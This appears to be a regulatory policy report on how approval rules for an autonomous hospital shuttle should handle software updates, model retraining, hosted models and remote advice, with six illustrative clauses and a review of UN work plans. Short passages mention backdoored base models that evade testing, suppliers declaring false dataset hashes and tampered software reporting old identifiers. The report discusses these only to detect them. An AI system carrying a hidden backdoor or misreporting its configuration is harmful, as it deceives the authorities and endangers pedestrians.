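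The EU's regulation for automated driving systems was made under the vehicle safety regulation (EUR-Lex). The Commission could therefore add training-data duties for the shuttle by amending the automated driving regulation. However, the Commission has to take certain requirements of the Act "into account", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. The duty to reassess a substantial modification is in a different part of the Act from those requirements.

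Amendments to the AI Act that postpone the high-risk duties are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Section A. Neither date applies to the shuttle's manufacturer, because vehicles are in Section B. The manufacturer's duties will change when the Commission changes the vehicle rules, and the AI Act sets no date for that.

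### Approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it express authority to do this in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer needs no new submission for changes that follow it, but usually needs one for changes that depart from it.

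A plan for the shuttle's detector might allow retraining on new images as long as the network's structure, inputs and outputs stay the same. The manufacturer would have to run the old and new versions on 10,000 recorded scenes, and could release the new one only if it performed no worse for any group of pedestrians, allowing a stated margin for chance. The retrained detector that missed 28 people on crutches instead of 10 would fail, even though it missed fewer people overall. The manufacturer would then have to correct it or ask the authority for a decision.

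Approving changes in advance would remove much of the delay from routine retraining, and the authority would examine the acceptance test before anyone was under pressure to release an update. This would require new UN provisions, because Regulation 156 has no procedure for approving a change that doesn't yet exist. Other countries would also have to trust the process, since they would be accepting future versions of the shuttle that no authority had examined.

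The Dutch proposal for an audited AI management system has a similar aim, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that it would also avoid AI tests for particular products. The American approach, in which the FDA reviews a plan for a particular device, would be safer for a pedestrian detector because a company with excellent procedures can still choose a poor test for detecting wheelchair users.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

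Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its requirements on how a vehicle drives rather than on its software. To obtain authorisation, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also provides for licensed operators of vehicles that have nobody on board to take charge. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

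The Act resulted from a review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. In its account of an early consultation, the Scottish Law Commission reported strong support for a safety assurance scheme, which would also need to deal with software updates. The Commission also proposed that every ADS have an entity that "vouches for the safety" of the system.

Under this approach, it matters less why a shuttle drives unsafely. If remote staff started advising the shuttles to cross solid lines at blind corners, the authority could act without deciding whether a staff manual is software. A licensed operator would also be directly answerable for its staff, whereas the UN regulations apply to them only through the manufacturer. But a test of how a vehicle drives doesn't by itself reveal that something has changed, so the authority might learn of the new advice from a collision.

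Much of the detail is still missing. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* describes a planned scheme to regulate vehicles throughout their lives, with two government agencies probably doing most of the work. In June 2026 the government began a consultation on draft safety principles, which will determine how it applies the Act's test. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the government had not yet responded to an earlier consultation on subjects including authorisation, cyber security and enforcement.

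The rules on updates are further ahead. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) announced that Regulations 155 and 156 would become compulsory in Great Britain from 1 June 2026 for new types of complete and base vehicles. Vehicles built in several stages will follow. A new shuttle type in Britain must therefore comply with Regulation 156, including its definition of an update, while the government finishes the rules under the Act.

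### Six illustrative clauses

The clauses below are illustrations written for this report, and no government or UN group has proposed them. They are written as additions to the UN rules, so they place every duty on the manufacturer. The time periods and limits are placeholders.

#### Change defined by its effect on driving

> **Illustrative clause.** A behaviour change is any change to the ADS or its off-board inputs that could alter how the ADS drives in conditions covered by its approval. Values and instructions within limits that the approval authority has assessed are not behaviour changes. Before making or allowing a behaviour change, the manufacturer shall assess the change as it would a software update.

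This would cover a threshold of 0.7 wherever the number was stored, and a staff manual that recommended crossing solid lines more often. The exception for assessed limits is needed because every route message changes how the shuttle drives. Nobody has to assess the 9.40 trip to the hospital as long as the route stays inside the approved area. The authority could treat the shuttle's memory of the cardboard nurse in the same way, assessing what the memory is allowed to do instead of each note.

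A manufacturer could exploit a loophole by asking for very wide limits. If it wanted to allow any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, it should have to show that the shuttle is safe throughout that range, including in combination with its other settings. Eight settings with five values each have 390,625 combinations, so the manufacturer would have a strong reason to ask for narrow limits or fewer adjustable settings.

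"Could alter" is vague, so a cautious company might assess harmless changes while a careless one assesses nothing. The authority could check compliance by replaying a fixed set of scenes under the old and new conditions. If the shuttle brakes later in some of them and the manufacturer has no assessment on file, the authority can easily establish the breach.

#### Records of off-board inputs

> **Illustrative clause.** The manufacturer shall ensure that there is a time-stamped record of each off-board input that affected the ADS's driving, including the input's source and version and the ADS's response. The record shall also list any support that the ADS requested but did not receive. The manufacturer shall keep the record for six months, or for ten years after a reportable event.

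The messages need little storage. If each shuttle runs for 16 hours a day and receives a route message every ten minutes, the fleet receives 3,840 messages a day. At two kilobytes each, a year's messages would take up about 2.8 gigabytes.

Remote advice is more expensive to record properly. Investigators would also need the video, because whether "Pass on the left" was sensible or reckless may depend on what the adviser could see. Keeping the video only for trips with a reportable event would limit the cost and protect the privacy of people outside the hospital. But the shuttle would have to hold recent video long enough for someone to realise that an event was reportable.

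An inspector could enforce this clause by choosing a trip at random and asking the manufacturer to reconstruct it. The existing UN text has a smaller gap of this kind. In October 2026 the UK listed drafting problems in the new rules for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of them is that the rules don't require a record of remote termination, in which someone disables the system from a distance.

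#### An inventory of models and training data

> **Illustrative clause.** For each version of the ADS, the manufacturer shall keep an inventory of the trained models that affect driving. Each entry shall list the model's supplier, the hash of its weights, its conversion settings, any base model, and the source, hash and labelling organisation of each training dataset. A supplier may give confidential details directly to the approval authority. The safety case shall address any detail that remains unknown.

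This inventory would include the base models and labelling firms that an ordinary SBOM leaves out. If somebody discovered a backdoor in a base model, authorities could use the inventory to find every approved vehicle affected.

The last sentence matters because suppliers could try to write "unknown" throughout. It won't always produce an answer, because the company that trained the base model may have collected billions of images without keeping a usable list. The manufacturer would then have to rely on tests or choose a better-documented model.

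An inspector can check in minutes whether the weights in a vehicle match the declared hash. Training data are much harder to verify, since a dishonest supplier could provide the hash of a cleaner dataset than the one it used. Retraining the network on the declared data wouldn't settle whether the supplier used it, because two training runs on the same data can produce different weights. The clause would work better for tracing known problems than for catching fraud.

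GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a September 2025 proposal from WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, for guidance on assessing AI datasets for automated driving. Such guidance could help an authority judge the entries in an inventory, but it couldn't oblige the manufacturer to keep one.

#### Notice from suppliers of hosted models

> **Illustrative clause.** The manufacturer shall not allow the ADS to rely on a hosted model or service unless the provider has agreed to give 30 days' notice of any behaviour change, to keep the previous version available during those 30 days, and to report an emergency change within 24 hours. The ADS shall remain safe if the service changes without notice or stops.

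The clause would apply even if the transport operator, and not the manufacturer, hired the route company.

A route company that changes its software several times a day couldn't give 30 days' notice each time. But if the shuttle rejected every route outside its assessed limits, most of those changes wouldn't count as behaviour changes and wouldn't require notice. Almost any new version of a hosted language model that advised the shuttle on how to pass obstacles could require notice, because it could alter that advice.

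The burden could be heavy for a small manufacturer. A large AI company may refuse special terms for a customer with 40 shuttles. The manufacturer would then have to run a model on its own servers or do without one.

A provider might also break its promise, or not realise that a change matters. The manufacturer could send the same 200 test requests every night and compare the answers. If a hidden change altered 2% of answers, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 would differ. This test works well for a route service that normally gives the same answer to the same question. Language models often vary their wording, so the manufacturer would have to compare the manoeuvres they recommend instead, over several nights.

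#### The cumulative effect of small updates

> **Illustrative clause.** The manufacturer shall compare each new version of the ADS with both the previous version and the version that the approval authority last assessed in full. If performance for any group of road users has fallen by more than the agreed limit since that assessment, the manufacturer shall obtain a new assessment before release.

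Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 20 children in 1,000 recorded scenes, and each fortnightly update adds one more miss. A single extra miss could easily be chance, so it would not alarm an engineer. After 12 updates, in less than six months, the detector misses 32.

Comparing newer versions with the original reveals the decline. If the first and twelfth versions disagree about 20 children, and the newer version is wrong about 16 of them, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about once in 170 trials. With an agreed limit of five extra misses per 1,000 scenes, the manufacturer would have had to stop at the sixth update.

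American law on medical devices uses a fixed baseline for a related reason. A company claiming that a new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA cleared or approved, not a version later changed under a plan.

The manufacturer could evade the clause by replacing the test scenes whenever the results were unfavourable, so it should keep the old scenes and add new ones. The authority should also hold some scenes of its own. This adds little extra work because the original version's results on the old scenes are already on file, and that version needs to be run again only on the new ones.

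#### An identifier for the whole configuration

> **Illustrative clause.** The manufacturer shall calculate an identifier from the programs, model weights, settings, maps and standing instructions that determine how the ADS drives, and from the limits on its off-board inputs and stored memory. The identifier shall change whenever any of these items changes. The vehicle shall record the identifier at the start of each trip and after any change. A new identifier does not by itself require a new approval.

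To calculate the identifier, the manufacturer hashes each item, puts the hashes in a fixed order and hashes the list. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would produce a different identifier, although the RXSWIN might stay the same. An investigator could compare the identifiers to establish whether two shuttles had the same configuration when they met the same pedestrian.

The identifier wouldn't show what had changed or whether the change mattered, so the manufacturer would need a register that linked each identifier to its contents. The clause excludes the contents of the shuttle's memory because 40 shuttles would otherwise have 40 identifiers after their first day. It also excludes individual messages, which belong in the record of off-board inputs.

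A manufacturer could avoid the obligation by leaving an inconvenient item off the list. To detect this, inspectors could change one setting on a test vehicle and check whether the identifier changes. They would also need assurance that the vehicle calculates the identifier from the files it is using, because tampered software could report the old identifier.

The last sentence of the clause limits the number of approvals. If each identifier required its own approval, a daily map update would mean 365 applications a year.

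### The case against new text

Opponents of new clauses can point out that Regulation 185 already requires a manufacturer to be able to defend its claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians. If a new threshold undermines the evidence for that claim, the manufacturer has to repair the safety case, however the threshold reached the vehicle. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Those conditions surely include a bad instruction from the route server.

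Neutral wording also lasts longer. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the UN rules for letting suppliers support different vehicle designs instead of tying them to one technical solution. A clause about prompts or model weights could become outdated before it took effect, and an engineer could avoid it by building a system that used neither.

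Japan made a related argument about crash recorders. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposed that any additional requirement should start from a clearly identified problem with the existing ones, and that more data should not be required just because it is available. The same principle would rule out an identifier that existed only because hashes are easy to compute. OICA's doubts about the RXSWIN would apply here too, since a second identifier means another register to maintain and cannot itself stop a shuttle.

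These objections are strongest against the clauses on the inventory and on notice from hosted suppliers, which name particular technologies and could be expensive. A good safety case should cover both subjects anyway, so it would be reasonable to try guidance first and see whether suppliers cooperate.

The objections are weaker against a definition based on the effect on driving, which is more neutral than Regulation 156's present wording because it applies regardless of how a change is delivered. They are also weak against records of off-board inputs. A safety case explains why the manufacturer expects the shuttle to drive safely, but after a collision investigators need to know what instructions the server sent. Without a record, they may be unable to tell whether the safety case was wrong or the shuttle received an instruction that the safety case had excluded.

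The safety case also depends on someone noticing that it needs revising. An engineer who doesn't think that changing a server setting counts as an update may never tell the safety team about the change. If regulators could adopt only two of the six clauses, they should choose the ones on the definition and the records, because both would help the authority find changes the manufacturer overlooked.

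### The UK's proposals of 2025

While governments were drafting the UN text on automated driving, the UK made several proposals about updates. GlobalAutoRegs gives the sequence:

- 10 July 2025: a proposal to address cyber security, software updates and electromagnetic compatibility
- 3 September: a further proposal on the same three subjects, with separate annexes on software updates and cyber security
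- 16 October: draft provisions for cyber security and software updates
- 6 November, revised on 28 November: a proposal to delete the paragraph on validating software updates.

GlobalAutoRegs gives a reason only for the deletion, which it describes as overdue since the group approved the October provisions. The UK was tidying up the draft, so its proposal isn't evidence that governments thought updates needed no validation. The separate annex may have seemed unnecessary because Regulation 156 already covers updates in countries that apply it. That reasoning would be weaker for Global Technical Regulation 26, which also serves countries, such as the United States, where Regulation 156 doesn't apply.

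### The UN's second phase

The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a mandate for a second phase of work in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group will review and amend Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 together. GlobalAutoRegs describes at least two rounds of amendments, and the group has set itself earlier internal milestones, listed by GlobalAutoRegs:

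| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 to 11 December 2026 | First session, in The Hague |
| End of October 2027 | Internal milestone for proposed amendments |
| January 2028, or sooner | Intermediate drafts go to the working party |
| End of October 2028 | Final internal milestone |
| January 2029 | Deadline for final drafts |

January 2029 is the deadline for proposals, not the date on which manufacturers must comply. The working party finished its draft of Regulation 185 in January 2026, and the regulation should take effect a year later. At the same pace, amendments from the final round would take effect around January 2030, and any transition period would delay compliance further.

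The group's list of work items covers some of the six subjects directly and others hardly at all. The table compares the illustrative clauses with the list in GlobalAutoRegs and with the mandate of the separate group on cyber security and software updates, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

| Subject of the clause | Closest UN work |
|---|---|
| Change defined by its effect | "System updates and thresholds" and "software parameter adaptation" |
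| Records of off-board inputs | Remote assistance, connectivity and data storage |
| Models and training data | No specific item, though end-to-end AI is on the list |
| Notice from hosted suppliers | No specific item, though connectivity is related |
| Cumulative effect of updates | Possibly "system updates and thresholds" |
| Identifier for the configuration | RXSWIN work in the cyber security and updates group |

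"Software parameter adaptation" could mean an engineer changing the shuttle's threshold or the shuttle adjusting it itself. The group should cover both, since they affect the pedestrian in front of the shuttle equally. If the group requires reassessment only when a single update has a large enough effect, and sets no limit on the total effect of all updates, the detector that misses one more child every fortnight could keep getting worse without ever being reassessed.

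The agenda for The Hague includes end-to-end systems, in-service monitoring and the consistency of requirements with their assessments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission has also proposed candidate amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, a division of responsibilities between manufacturers and operators, and a requirement to use findings from the road in corrective action and reviews of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs). A recovery plan would be useful if one edited instruction made all 40 shuttles drive too close to cyclists. Dividing responsibilities would help with the operator's remote staff, provided the rules still identified who must assess a change in their advice.

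The cyber security and updates group may continue until November 2029. Its mandate includes possibly classifying updates into categories and helping to apply the software provisions in Global Technical Regulation 26. This overlaps with another group's work on system updates, so each group could leave server settings to the other.

A separate workshop on implementing Regulation 185 can propose amendments until November 2028. If an authority finds during an early approval that it can't reconstruct what a route server sent to a shuttle, it could bring that example to the workshop in time for the final round.

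The mandate also limits what the second phase can produce, because the group decides by consensus and its proposals must be performance-based and technology-neutral. The definition of a behaviour change would fit those terms well. A compulsory list of training datasets would face more resistance, and a government that wants one would have to show why testing the finished vehicle is not enough. Its best example would probably be a backdoor, which ordinary tests can miss.
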